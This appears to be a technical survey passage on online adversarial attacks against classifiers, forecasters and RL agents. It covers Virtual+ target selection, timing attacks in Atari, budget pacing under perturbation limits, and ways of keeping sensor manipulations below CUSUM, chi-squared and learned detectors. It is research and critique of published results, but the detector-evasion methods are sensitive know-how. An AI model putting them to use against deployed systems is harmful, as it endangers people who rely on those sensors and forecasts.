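An attacker who perturbs every step gives a defender many chances to notice, especially if the defender's detector stores past queries. Mladenovic and colleagues therefore study a problem in which the attacker may attack at most $k$ of the $n$ items in a stream and cannot return to a skipped item. The attacker aims to use these attempts on the items that are easiest to attack.

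The value of an item is the victim's loss on it after the perturbation,

$$v_i=\mathcal L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

and the attacker wants the chosen items to have the largest possible total value. For each item, the attacker first computes $\delta_i$ with a standard method such as FGSM or PGD and then decides whether to send it. An attacker with white-box access can calculate $v_i$ exactly at that point.

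### One attempt and a hundred items

With a single attempt ($k=1$), the attacker faces the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy is to let some candidates pass and then take the first one who is better than all of them. With 100 items, the attacker should let the first 37 pass and then attack the next item that is better than all of them.

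To find the chance of success, suppose the best item is in position $j$, after the watching period. The attacker gets to it only if no earlier item triggered the attack, which means that the best of the first $j-1$ items was among the 37 watched. This has probability $37/(j-1)$. Each position is equally likely, so the chance of attacking the best item is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=38}^{100}\frac{37}{j-1}\approx0.371.$$

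In another 37% of cases the best item passes during the watching period, and in the remaining 26% the attacker uses the attempt too early. Watching only 10 items reduces the chance of success to 23%, because the attacker then accepts an item that only has to be better than those ten. Watching 70 reduces it to 25%, because the best item has usually passed by then. For long streams, the best share of the stream to watch and the chance of success both approach $1/e$, or about 36.8%.

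Gong and colleagues described a similar trade-off between waiting and acting, but without an exact solution. The secretary problem has an exact solution because the items arrive in random order.

### Virtual+ step by step

For several attempts, Mladenovic and colleagues propose an algorithm called Virtual+:

1. The attacker lets the first $t$ items pass and keeps a list of the $k$ highest values among them.
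2. The attacker compares each new item with the lowest value on the list.
3. If the new item is at least as good and an attempt is left, the attacker attacks it. The new value then replaces the lowest one on the list.
4. The attacker stops after $k$ attacks.

Suppose ten items have the values 3, 8, 5, 6, 4, 7, 10, 2, 9 and 1, and the attacker has two attempts and watches the first four items without attacking. The attacker keeps a list of the two highest values seen, which are then 8 and 6. The fifth item, 4, is too low. The sixth, 7, beats 6, so the attacker attacks it, and the list becomes 8 and 7. The seventh, 10, beats 7, so the attacker uses the second attempt on it. The total is 17, compared with 19 for an offline attacker, who would choose 10 and 9.

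An older algorithm, Virtual, also requires that the value dropping off the list come from the watching period before it attacks an item. In the example, it attacks 7 but skips 10, because 10 would replace the 7 just added. It later attacks 9, for a total of 16. This condition ensures that Virtual never makes more than $k$ attacks, which simplifies the proofs. Virtual+ omits the condition and counts its attacks instead.

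The best watching period is 38.2% of the stream for $k=2$ and between about 37% and 39% for the larger values of $k$ that Mladenovic and colleagues list, up to 600. A short calculation explains why it changes so little. In random order, the item in position $i$ is among the $k$ best so far with probability $k/i$. The number of items after the watching period that an attacker with unlimited attempts would attack is therefore, on average, about

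$$\sum_{i=t+1}^{n}\frac{k}{i}\approx k\ln\frac nt.$$

This equals $k$ when $t$ is about 37% of $n$, so the attempts tend to run out near the end of the stream.

### What the competitive ratio guarantees

The competitive ratio is the fraction of the offline optimum that an algorithm is guaranteed to obtain on average over all orders of the items. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that Virtual+ has a ratio of at least 0.427 for $k=2$, 0.457 for $k=3$ and 0.4769 for $k=4$ on long streams.

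The case $k=2$ shows where the number comes from. One of the two best items in the whole stream always beats the lowest value on the list. The attacker therefore attacks it unless it arrives during the watching period or after both attempts are gone. The first has a probability of 38.2% and the second about 19.0%, which leaves 42.7%. Both of the best items have this chance, so the attacker obtains at least 42.7% of their total value on average. Anything gained from other items comes on top. With a watching period of $\alpha n$, the general formula for $k=2$ is

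$$C_2\ge\max_\alpha\ \alpha\big(3(1-\alpha)+2\alpha\ln\alpha\big).$$

Virtual guarantees only $1/e$, or 0.368. The paper proves that, for $k$ below 5, Virtual+ beats the previously published algorithms with a single watching period, although its abstract claims that Virtual+ is the best of all such algorithms. For $k$ from 5 to 100, the Single-Ref algorithm has a higher ratio. It compares every new item with one fixed value from the watching period, and the attacker has to choose in advance which value to use.

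Virtual+ also makes poor use of a large number of attempts. Even with hundreds of attempts, it watches at least 37% of the stream without attacking, so it misses at least that share of the best items. Mladenovic and colleagues cite a 2005 algorithm by Robert Kleinberg whose ratio approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

OGD's regret bound guarantees that the attacker's average shortfall shrinks as the stream gets longer, but only relative to a fixed perturbation. A competitive ratio compares the attacker with an offline optimum computed from the whole stream, but an attacker with a ratio of 0.427 may fall 57% short of that optimum however long the stream is.

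Some problems allow a regret bound but no useful competitive ratio. On the stream with random signs, for example, no online attacker could guarantee a positive fraction of the clairvoyant attacker's gain. A ratio is possible in the secretary problem because the attacker learns each item's value before committing and the items arrive in random order.

### Values from a substitute model

An attacker without access to the victim has to estimate the values with a substitute model. Let $\gamma$ be the chance that an item truly among the $k$ best also ranks among the $k$ best on the substitute. If the estimates are independent of one another, the competitive ratio with estimated values, $C_s$, satisfies

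$$C\ge C_s\ge\gamma C.$$

If $k=2$ and the substitute identifies a top item 80% of the time, the attacker is still guaranteed $0.8\times0.427$, or about 34%, of the optimum.

In practice $\gamma$ can be much lower. In a test on 10,000 MNIST digits with $k=1000$, only about 230 to 324 of the 1,000 best items were also among the best on the substitute, depending on the attack. Since $C$ cannot exceed 0.63 here, the guarantee is at most 20%. Virtual+ did somewhat better, attacking about 22% of the best items with PGD and 27% with FGSM.

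### Tests on image classifiers

Mladenovic and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They shuffled the test images into a random stream, usually 1,000 times. The attacker computed each perturbation on a substitute model, with either FGSM or 40 steps of PGD, and never queried the victim model. Some victim models were ordinary classifiers, and others were adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images to resist attacks.

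The offline optimum in these tests uses the same perturbations as Virtual+, but has the advantage of choosing images using the whole stream and the victim's true loss. The table gives the share of attacked images that the victim labelled wrongly with $k=1000$.

| Victims | Attack | Random choice | Virtual+ | Offline optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | FGSM | 32.5% | 91.7% | 97.2% |
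| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | PGD | 38.7% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | FGSM | 2.1% | 12.7% | 18.9% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | PGD | 1.9% | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | FGSM | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| MNIST, ordinary | FGSM | 45.7% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| MNIST, ordinary | PGD | 67.9% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | FGSM | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
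| ImageNet, ordinary | PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, using Virtual+ to choose which images to attack nearly tripled the success of FGSM. Virtual reached 68.9% in the same test, so dropping its extra condition, as Virtual+ does, made a large difference. Single-Ref reached only 48.6%, but the researchers had to search for its settings at $k=1000$ because none had been published.

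Virtual+ came much closer to the optimum than its competitive ratio suggests. In the first row of the table, it attacked only 49% of the 1,000 best images but obtained 70.5% of the optimum's total loss. The other images it chose were usually easy enough to get misclassified, and a wrong label counts the same whether the loss is high or very high.

About 2.1% of attacks on adversarially trained MNIST models worked, or 210 out of 10,000, so even the optimal choice of images could not make all 1,000 attempts succeed. With only ten attempts, Virtual+ succeeded in 68.2% of them and the optimal choice in 80%.

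The success rates may include images that the victim would have mislabelled without an attack. The algorithm counts every wrong label as a success, and adversarial training tends to make a model less accurate on clean images. An attacker who looks for high losses will readily pick such images. Testing the victim on clean versions of the chosen images would show how often this happened.

### When a weaker attack wins

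PGD fooled ordinary classifiers more often than FGSM when the attacker chose images at random, but FGSM did better on all three datasets when the attacker used Virtual+ to choose them. Mladenovic and colleagues traced this to the scores on the substitute model. PGD reaches high scores even on images where the attack does not transfer to the victim, so a high PGD score is weak evidence of success, and FGSM's highest scores are better evidence.

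For example, suppose one attack works on 70 of 100 images, but its scores don't distinguish these from the other 30. A second attack works on 60, and its highest-scoring images are all among those 60. With ten attempts, the first attack succeeds about seven times and the second ten times. An attacker who can choose targets needs reliable scores more than a high average success rate.

The same reasoning explains why Virtual+ fooled adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models more often than ordinary ones (91.7% versus 85.2% with FGSM). Fewer attacks work on adversarially trained models, but the scores separate successful attacks from failed ones more clearly. PGD was still slightly stronger than FGSM there, so FGSM's advantage is not general.

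### An optimum below random choice

For PGD on ordinary MNIST models, the table gives 67.9% for random choice and 49.6% for the offline optimum. The version Mladenovic and colleagues published at ICLR 2022 has the same figures. A true optimum could not be lower than random choice. If 67.9% of all attacks work, about 6,800 of the 10,000 images are successes, and an attacker who knows the victim's true loss could easily find 1,000 of them.

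Chance is an unlikely explanation. The error bars in the longer version of the paper suggest that single runs with random choice vary by 18 percentage points, but even then an average over 1,000 runs should be accurate to about 0.6 points.

The optimum also looks too low in the other rows for ordinary models. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, 59.2% of all attacks work, so attacking the 1,000 images with the highest losses should succeed almost every time, but the reported rate is 86.5%. The researchers may have ranked the images for these rows by the substitute's loss. This would also explain why Virtual+, which uses the same loss, is always within 1.3 points of the supposed optimum. The rows for adversarially trained models do not have this problem, so they are better evidence of how close Virtual+ comes to an offline attacker.

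### Streams that are not in random order

The guarantee for Virtual+ requires the data to arrive in random order, which the experiments ensured by shuffling. Camera frames, speech and sensor readings arrive in an order the attacker does not control, and neighbouring items tend to be alike.

Suppose 100 items have values that rise steadily from 1 to 100, as might happen when a car approaches a difficult bend. An attacker with three attempts watches the first 39 items and then attacks the next three, because each is the best so far. The total is $40+41+42=123$, or 41% of the offline optimum of 297. If the values fall from 100 to 1 instead, every later item is worth less than the first 39, so the attacker never attacks.

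No algorithm can give a useful guarantee for every order of items. Suppose an attacker has one attempt, and each item is worth a thousand times as much as the one before until the values drop to zero at an unknown point. Only the last item before the drop is worth much. The attacker's chances of acting at the $n$ possible positions add up to at most 1, so at some position the chance is at most $1/n$. If the drop comes right after that position, the attacker has at most a $1/n$ chance of catching the valuable item.

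The victim models were also classifiers without memory. On a recurrent model, an early attack could change the value of attacking every later item, so the attacker would have to consider how attempts work together, which the secretary problem leaves out.

The attacker also has to know the length of the stream to set the watching period. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest that the attacker can fix the length by choosing when to be active, for example, only while a car passes a certain place.

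### Moments that matter to an agent

In a control task, an error does more harm at some moments than at others, so an attacker with few attempts should save them for the moments when an error would do the most harm. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the example of the video game Pong. A wrong movement does no harm while the ball is far away, but causes the agent to miss the ball when it is close to the paddle.

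Finding the best moments exactly is impractical, because an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible combinations. Lin and colleagues instead used the agent's own preferences as a guide. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the attacker computes

$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s)$$

and attacks whenever $c(s)$ is at or above a threshold $\beta$. If the agent gives three actions the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, $c$ is 0.85, and the choice probably matters. If all three are close to a third, $c$ is near zero and an attack would be wasted. For agents that estimate the value of each action, the attacker first converts the estimates into probabilities. The perturbation itself aims to make the agent take its least preferred action.

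Lin and colleagues tested this on five Atari games, with agents trained by two methods that were standard at the time. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking every step. They found this rate by trying different thresholds and taking the lowest attack rate that was sufficient. An attacker with a single episode would have to choose the threshold $\beta$ beforehand, and the rule does not limit the number of attacks if the agent has strong preferences throughout. They also did not test attacks on a random 25% of steps, so the results do not show how much good timing reduced the number of attacks needed.

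Mladenovic and colleagues do not count this work as online, because the attacker trains a predictive model beforehand by interacting with the environment. Their objection applies to the second attack in the same paper, which uses a video prediction model to lure the agent to a chosen state. The timing rule needs no such model. The attacker uses only the current state to make each decision and never revisits it, although choosing a good threshold may take practice runs.

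### A threshold that follows the stream

A fixed threshold fails if the stream changes. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) use a threshold that adjusts itself. They attack a convolutional network that forecasts the next value of a household's electricity use from a short window of recent data. The attacker has white-box access and keeps only a limited buffer of past data.

The rule relies on prediction intervals. Besides its forecast, the system gives a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. To calibrate these bounds, it measures how far the true values in a set of held-out data fall outside them and adjusts them accordingly. At each step, the attacker does the following:

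1. Compute the width $W_t$ of the current interval.
2. Set the threshold $T_t$ so that about 90% of the recent widths lie below it.
3. Attack if $W_t\ge T_t$, and otherwise leave the input unchanged.

With this setting, the attacker perturbs roughly a tenth of the steps. Unlike Virtual+, the rule has no fixed end and no strict limit on the number of attacks. If the widths rise steadily, each new width exceeds the threshold and the attacker perturbs every step.

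Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues select steps where the model's interval is wide. A wide interval means that the model is unsure, so these are the steps that are hardest to forecast, many of them during peaks in demand. The researchers mistakenly describe them as the steps where the model is most confident and state that a larger width means higher confidence, although they also explain that intervals widen when demand is volatile.

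The main result is an error up to 2.42 times that of an attack that does not select its moments, rather than that of an unattacked model, while attacking fewer than 10% of steps. The table gives the root mean squared error on attacked steps for the Basic Iterative Method, which applies FGSM in several small steps. The data, scaled to run from 0 to 1, come from one household with about two million readings and from 25 houses in the Austin area (Pecan Street).

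| Data | Limit $\epsilon$ | Selected steps | No selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.2 |
| Household | 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 1.4 |
| Household | 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.1 |
| Pecan Street | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 2.4 |
| Pecan Street | 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.140 | 1.9 |
| Pecan Street | 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 1.6 |

The forecaster may have made large errors on the selected steps even without an attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not report its clean error on those steps, but their other results suggest that it was large. On the household data, tripling the perturbation limit raised the error by 0.158 under the non-selective attack but by only 0.030 under the selective one. If the perturbations had caused most of the error on the selected steps, larger ones should have raised it more, unless the attack had already reached its full effect at the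 smallest limit.

A higher error per attack also doesn't necessarily mean more damage overall. The paper describes the baseline both as attacking every step and as having an attack rate similar to the selective attack's. If the baseline attacked every step, its mean squared error in the fourth row would be 0.010 over the whole stream. The selective attack, on a tenth of the steps, would contribute only 0.0058 to its own whole-stream average, and the rest would have to come from the model's ordinary errors.

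The selective attack was harder to detect in these tests. With FGSM at the smallest limit on the household data, it reduced a detector's F1-score from 0.369 to 0.165. Both missed attacks and false alarms lower this score. The detector still found many of the attacks but also flagged many clean inputs. False alarms lower the score more when attacks are rare, so a difference in attack rates could explain part of the drop.

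## How are limits on the perturbation kept when earlier changes cannot be undone?

Some limits apply to each time step separately, and an online attacker can meet them as easily as an offline one. If the size of each change is capped, the attacker clips each perturbation before sending it, and later data cannot make it violate the cap. Other limits link the steps, such as caps on the total energy of the perturbations, the number of steps changed, or the difference between consecutive perturbations. A detector that adds up small signs of tampering also links the steps.

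An offline attacker handles a linked limit by projecting the whole sequence after each PGD step. For a cap on total energy, the projection multiplies every perturbation by the same factor, so enlarging the tenth perturbation shrinks the first. The online attacker has already sent the first and can only fit the current perturbation into what remains. If the squared perturbations may sum to at most $B$, the attacker can use

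$$|\delta_t|\le\sqrt{B-\sum_{i<t}\delta_i^2}.$$

If the limit is a number of changed steps, like Gong and colleagues' five bursts of noise, the attacker counts how many changes are left. It can always stay within the limit by stopping, but it is difficult to save enough changes for important steps that arrive later.

### A budget for four steps

Suppose the gain at each step is the perturbation multiplied by a sensitivity, which measures how much a unit of perturbation at that step advances the attacker's goal. Four steps have sensitivities 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the squared perturbations may sum to at most 1.

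The offline attacker sets each perturbation to $\delta_i=s_i/\sqrt{28}$, where 28 is the sum of the squared sensitivities. The gain is $\sqrt{28}$, about 5.29, and the last step uses 89% of the budget. An online attacker who learns each sensitivity only when its step arrives could split the budget evenly, with a perturbation of 0.5 at each step, and gain 4. A greedy attacker uses the whole budget on the first step and gains 1.

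If the order were 5, 1, 1, 1, the greedy attacker would gain 5 and beat the even split. At the first step, an online attacker cannot tell which of these streams it faces. The even split is the cautious choice because, over $n$ steps with no negative sensitivities, it gains at least $1/\sqrt n$ of the offline optimum, or half when $n = 4$. The fraction it gains is lowest when only one step has any effect.

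### Pacing by a running price

The offline solution depends on future steps only through a single number, so an attacker who knew that number could choose each perturbation without knowing anything else about those steps. The number is a penalty $\lambda$ on each unit of squared perturbation. If the attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximise $s_t\delta-\lambda\delta^2$, the best choice is $\delta=s_t/(2\lambda)$, and setting $\lambda=\sqrt{28}/2$, about 2.65, gives exactly the offline perturbations.

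Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, show how to learn such a price while requests arrive. Their examples are airlines selling a limited number of seats and advertisers bidding from a fixed budget. In the attacker's case, the method works as follows:

1. The attacker sees the input and finds the perturbation with the largest gain after subtracting its cost at the current price $\lambda_t$.
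2. If that perturbation would exceed the remaining budget, the attacker reduces it to fit.
3. The attacker compares the energy spent with the target $B/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, and updates the price:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\big(\delta_t^2-B/T\big)\Big).$$

The penalty rises when perturbation exceeds the target, which makes the next perturbations smaller, and falls when perturbation is below the target. The table shows the gains on three short streams, with $\eta=1$ and a starting penalty of 2.

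| Method | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline optimum | 5.29 | 5.29 | 2.00 |
| Even split | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Everything on the first step | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Running price | 5.21 | 5.00 | 1.17 |

On the first stream, the attacker uses perturbations of about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.31 and still has 77% of the budget for the last step. On the third stream, the same high starting penalty on using the budget leaves two thirds of it unused. The high penalty saves budget for better steps that may come later, and four steps are too few to correct it if it is set too high.

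The starting price matters less on long streams. Balseiro and colleagues prove that if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the budget grows in proportion to $T$, the shortfall against the offline optimum grows only with $\sqrt T$. The offline optimum may spend a different amount at every step, so it is a much stronger benchmark than the fixed perturbation in OGD's regret bound. The price method can compete with it because the attacker sees what each perturbation would gain before choosing one, and can use past inputs to estimate the right price for later ones. Apart from logarithmic factors, the same rate holds for seasonal inputs and for inputs whose dependence on the past fades, both of which describe sensor data better than independent draws do.

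If an adversary chooses the inputs, no method can make the average shortfall vanish. The price method then guarantees only a fixed fraction of the optimum, called its competitive ratio, which falls as the budget becomes scarcer. For repeated second-price auctions, *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* (2023) gives the best possible ratio as the budget per period divided by the highest value. A bidder whose budget per period is a tenth of the highest value is therefore guaranteed only a tenth of the optimum.

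The method does not require concave gains, but the attacker must solve each single-step problem, which PGD may fail to do. The guarantee also doesn't cover recurrent victim models, because the theory assumes that a perturbation affects only its own step.

### Overspending for a while

An attacker with a loudspeaker learns the gain only after playing the noise, so the first step of the pacing method is impossible. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, combine OGD with a price instead. Let $g(\delta)=\|\delta\|^2-B/T$ be the spending above target. In the notation for gains, their two updates are

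$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi\big(\delta_t+\eta(\nabla q_t(\delta_t)-\lambda_t\nabla g(\delta_t))\big),$$

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_t+\eta(g(\delta_t)-c\,\eta\lambda_t)\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ only keeps the perturbation inside a large ball that contains the allowed set, and $c$ is a constant. The term with $c$ stops the penalty weight from growing so large that the steps become unstable.

The penalty weight on perturbations has to change as the attacker uses its budget. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that if OGD uses a fixed penalty weight, some stream makes either the regret or the amount over budget grow in proportion to $T$. The four-step example illustrates the problem, because with a fixed weight the attacker uses 25 times as much of the budget when the sensitivity is 5 as when it is 1.

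With the moving price and concave gains, regret grows as $\sqrt T$ and total overspending grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, the limit on overspending over 10,000 steps is 1,000, an average of 0.1 per step, and halving that average takes a stream 16 times longer. The attacker may therefore be over budget for long periods and even at the end.

The benchmark in this theorem is the best fixed perturbation that stays within the target at every step. Ordinary OGD, projected onto the same per-step target, already has $\sqrt T$ regret against it and never exceeds the target. Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to avoid projections that are slow to compute, but here the projection only clips the perturbation's energy, which takes almost no time. Risking a violation would be worthwhile only if the attacker gained from using energy unevenly across steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee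 such a gain.

An attacker who needs to finish a stream of $T$ steps within budget can aim below the target by a margin proportional to $T^{-1/4}$. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that, under an extra condition on the constraint, a long enough stream then ends within budget, but the regret bound rises to $T^{3/4}$. On short streams, the margin can be larger than the target. If the constant of proportionality were 1, the margin would be 0.47 per step for a 20-step stream. The running total can still exceed the budget partway through the stream.

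Later methods exceed the limit by less. *A Low Complexity Algorithm with $O(\sqrt{T})$ Regret and $O(1)$ Constraint Violations* (2016) gives an algorithm whose total violation stays below a constant, however long the stream is, while its regret still grows with $\sqrt T$. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) describes a version by Neely and Yu for limits that change over time, in which regret and total violation both grow with $\sqrt T$.

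These totals let later steps below the limit cancel earlier excesses. That is reasonable if a defender measures the average noise level at the end of a recording, but useless if the first excess triggers an alarm. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds up only the excesses. One setting of its method gives $\sqrt T$ regret and a cumulative excess of at most $T^{1/4}$, which is 10 for 10,000 steps if the constants are 1. This measure suits a limit that should hold at every step, but it is too strict for a limit on the total. The offline optimum in the four-step example would have an excess of 0.64, because its last step uses 0.89 against a target of 0.25.

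### A stream of unknown length

To pace the perturbations, the attacker must know the length $T$ to set the per-step target $B/T$. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of 1 and the squared perturbations can sum to at most 1. An attacker who knows the length uses a perturbation of $1/\sqrt T$ at each step and gains $\sqrt T$. An attacker who expects 4 steps but gets 16 uses up the budget by the fourth and gains 2 instead of 4. If the attacker expects 16 steps but gets 4, the gain is 1 instead of 2, and three quarters of the budget is left unspent.

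If the limit is an average level instead of a fixed total, the attacker knows the target per step without knowing the stream's length $T$. Only the step size $\eta$ then depends on $T$. Mahdavi and colleagues assume $T$ is known and note that standard techniques can relax this. One such technique restarts with a doubled guess for $T$ whenever the stream outlasts the current guess. With a fixed total, restarting doesn't help, because it adds no budget.

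The attacker can instead make each perturbation smaller than the last, for instance with $\delta_t^2=1/(t(t+1))$, so that the squares always sum to less than a budget of 1. This gains 81% of the optimum on 4 steps and 71% on 16, but only about 9% on 10,000. No schedule can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum for every sequence length. The optimum grows as $\sqrt T$, and to keep up with it the perturbations would have to shrink no faster than about $1/\sqrt t$ on average, so the sum of their squares would grow without limit.

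Knowing roughly how long streams tend to last makes the problem easier. Balseiro and colleagues extend their method to random lengths. *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* describes a version of the price method whose spending target can differ from step to step. An attacker who expects most conversations to end within a minute could set high targets for the first minute and low ones afterwards.

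### One perturbation for each timestamp

Forecasting models also link steps, because their input windows overlap. A model that reads the last 96 values to make each forecast reads every value up to 96 times. Earlier attacks computed a separate perturbation for each window, so they could raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. An attacker who alters a reading before it enters the record cannot do this, because the record holds only one value for each time.

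Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require a single perturbation $p_t$ for each timestamp. If $v_t$ is the true value, the constraint is

$$\delta_{n,l}=p_{n+l-1}\ \text{ for every window } n \text{ and position } l,\qquad |p_t|\le\epsilon|v_t|.$$

In their main tests $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so no value changes by more than 10%.

The MI-TGAM method makes ten passes over the test data. In each pass, it computes the gradient of the forecast error for every window and adds up the gradients that belong to the same timestamp. It then changes each value by 1% of its size according to the sign of the accumulated gradient, with momentum from earlier passes, and clips the total change to 10%.

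Su and colleagues tested four forecasting models on transformer measurements (ETT), electricity use and road traffic. To make the older attacks meet the constraint, they randomly picked one of the conflicting perturbations for each timestamp. The table gives the average increase in mean squared error. The transfer tests used a substitute model.

| Data | White-box, best older attack | White-box, MI-TGAM | Transfer, best older attack | Transfer, MI-TGAM |
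|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 6.4% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 8.4% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The white-box result for electricity depends heavily on one model, iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%. Random selection is also a weak way to adapt the older attacks, because it leaves neighbouring values with perturbations designed for different windows. Averaging the conflicting perturbations would have been a fairer baseline.

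Attacks are much weaker when they must perturb each timestamp the same way in every window. On traffic data with the TimesNet model, FGSM raised the error by 85.9% when it could perturb each window separately, but by only 3.8% when each timestamp had one randomly selected perturbation. MI-TGAM raised it by 15.5% with one perturbation per timestamp. Attack strengths reported for separate windows can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker could do by altering the recorded data.

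The attack is offline, although its perturbations are consistent in time. The last window that contains $v_t$ starts at $t$, and its error depends on the true values up to 191 steps later (95 more inputs and 96 values to forecast). With hourly data, the attacker would need to know almost eight days of the future before changing the current reading. Repeated passes extend this dependence further, because each perturbation responds to the later ones from the previous pass.

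An online attack on the readings meets the constraint automatically, because each value passes the attacker only once. To turn MI-TGAM into an online attack, the attacker would have to forecast both the later inputs and the values the model is supposed to predict.

### Limits on size and on the share of altered steps

An attacker who does not know the correct forecast can use the model's own clean forecast in its place and push the output away from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, do this in their tests of large forecasting models trained on data from many fields. They limit the size of each change and the share of steps that change:

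$$\|\delta\|_0\le rL,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\,\mathrm{var}(x).$$

Here $L$ is the length of the input window, usually 128 steps, $r$ is the share of steps the attacker may alter, and $\mathrm{var}(x)$ is the variance of the window. With $r=0.25$, the attacker may change 32 of the 128 values. Searching for the best 32 would take too long, so by default the attack changes the last 32, because inputs close to the start of the forecast were found to influence it most.

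PGD raised the error of TimesFM by an average of 15 to 49 times its clean error, depending on the dataset, across four values each of $r$ and $\epsilon$. For the three other models that Zhang and colleagues attacked with PGD, the average increase ranged from 4% to 163%. Larger changes and a larger share of altered steps made the untargeted attacks stronger. Attacks towards a chosen forecast stopped improving beyond a certain budget and sometimes overshot the target.

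With $r=0.5$, extending the window from 128 to 512 steps increased the error more than sevenfold. Because $r$ limits the share of values the attacker can alter, the longer window also raised the number of alterable values from 64 to 256, which may explain part of the increase.

These limits apply to one window, and keeping them on a live stream is harder. The newest values are the most useful to alter, and an online attacker still controls them. But an altered reading stays altered in every later window that contains it. If the attacker alters every new reading, every reading in the window is altered after 128 steps. To keep $r=0.25$ in every window, the attacker can alter at most 32 of any 128 consecutive readings. Altering 32 in a row and then leaving 96 alone meets the limit, but the altered readings fill the last 32 positions for only one forecast in 128.

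The limit on size can also change after the attacker has acted. If the variance of the current window is 1 and $\epsilon=0.25$, a change of 0.25 is allowed. If the variance of a later window falls to 0.2, the limit for that window is 0.05, but the old change is still 0.25. An offline attacker could reduce the old change, but an online attacker can only keep changes below the current limit, based on a guess about how far the variance might fall.

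### Smooth changes and accumulating detectors

Under a smoothness limit, each perturbation may differ from the previous one by at most $\rho$. An online attacker keeps this limit by clipping each new perturbation to the range from $\delta_{t-1}-\rho$ to $\delta_{t-1}+\rho$, as well as to the usual size limit $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=0.02$, it takes ten steps to move from −0.1 to 0.1. If the best direction reverses, an online attacker without a forecast can start turning only when the reversal happens, whereas an offline attacker can start earlier. The attacker also can't always stop immediately, because a drop from 0.1 to zero would break the limit.

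Detectors can impose similar limits on a sensor attack. Many compare each reading with a prediction from earlier readings, and the difference is called the residual, $r_t$. A chi-squared detector checks the squared residuals, scaled by their normal variation. If it sums them over recent steps, the attacker has an energy budget that refills as old residuals drop out. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector instead keeps a running score,

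$$S_t=\max\big(0,\ S_{t-1}+|r_t|-b\big),$$

and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An attacker who knows the score can avoid the alarm by keeping $|r_t|$ at or below $b+\tau-S_{t-1}$.

Suppose the four sensitivities are again 1, 1, 1 and 5, with $b=0.1$, $\tau=0.3$ and a residual equal to the perturbation. An attacker who uses the largest allowed perturbation immediately sends 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and gains 1.1. An attacker who saves the reserve for the last step sends 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and gains 2.3. Unlike with an energy budget, going below 0.1 while the score is zero does not allow a larger perturbation later, because the score cannot become negative.

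The attacker can do much more if the prediction depends on the altered readings. Suppose the true value is constant and the detector predicts that each reading will equal the last. The residual is then the change in the perturbation, so increasing the perturbation by 0.1 at every step never raises the score. After 50 steps, the reading is wrong by 5. If the attacker then stops altering the readings, the residual is 5 and the alarm goes off. Returning to the true value without an alarm takes 47 steps, one of 0.4 and 46 of 0.1. An attacker who wants the readings to be correct again by the end of the stream, without an alarm, therefore has to start the return well before then.

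Real residuals also contain noise, which uses up part of the allowance. An interceptor sees the noise in the current reading and can adjust the perturbation to it, but an attacker who must commit before the reading arrives has to leave room for the worst likely noise.

A detector may also be a neural network with no simple formula for what it allows. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, train a discriminator to estimate the probability $D(x)$ that someone has altered a series. They first train it on strong attacks, then repeatedly weaken the attacks by 20% and train it further until its accuracy falls to 90%. The attack then takes gradient steps to increase

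$$\mathcal L\big(f(x),y\big)-\alpha\log D(x),$$

where $f$ is the victim classifier and a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on staying hidden. This weight works like a fixed price on suspicion, so it discourages detection without setting a firm limit.

The method is offline because every gradient step can revise the whole series. An online attacker could apply the same objective to the series so far, but could not remove an earlier perturbation if later data made it look suspicious. A discriminator trained on complete series might also misjudge a partial one, so the attacker would need one trained on partial series, as well as a forecast of the rest of the series.

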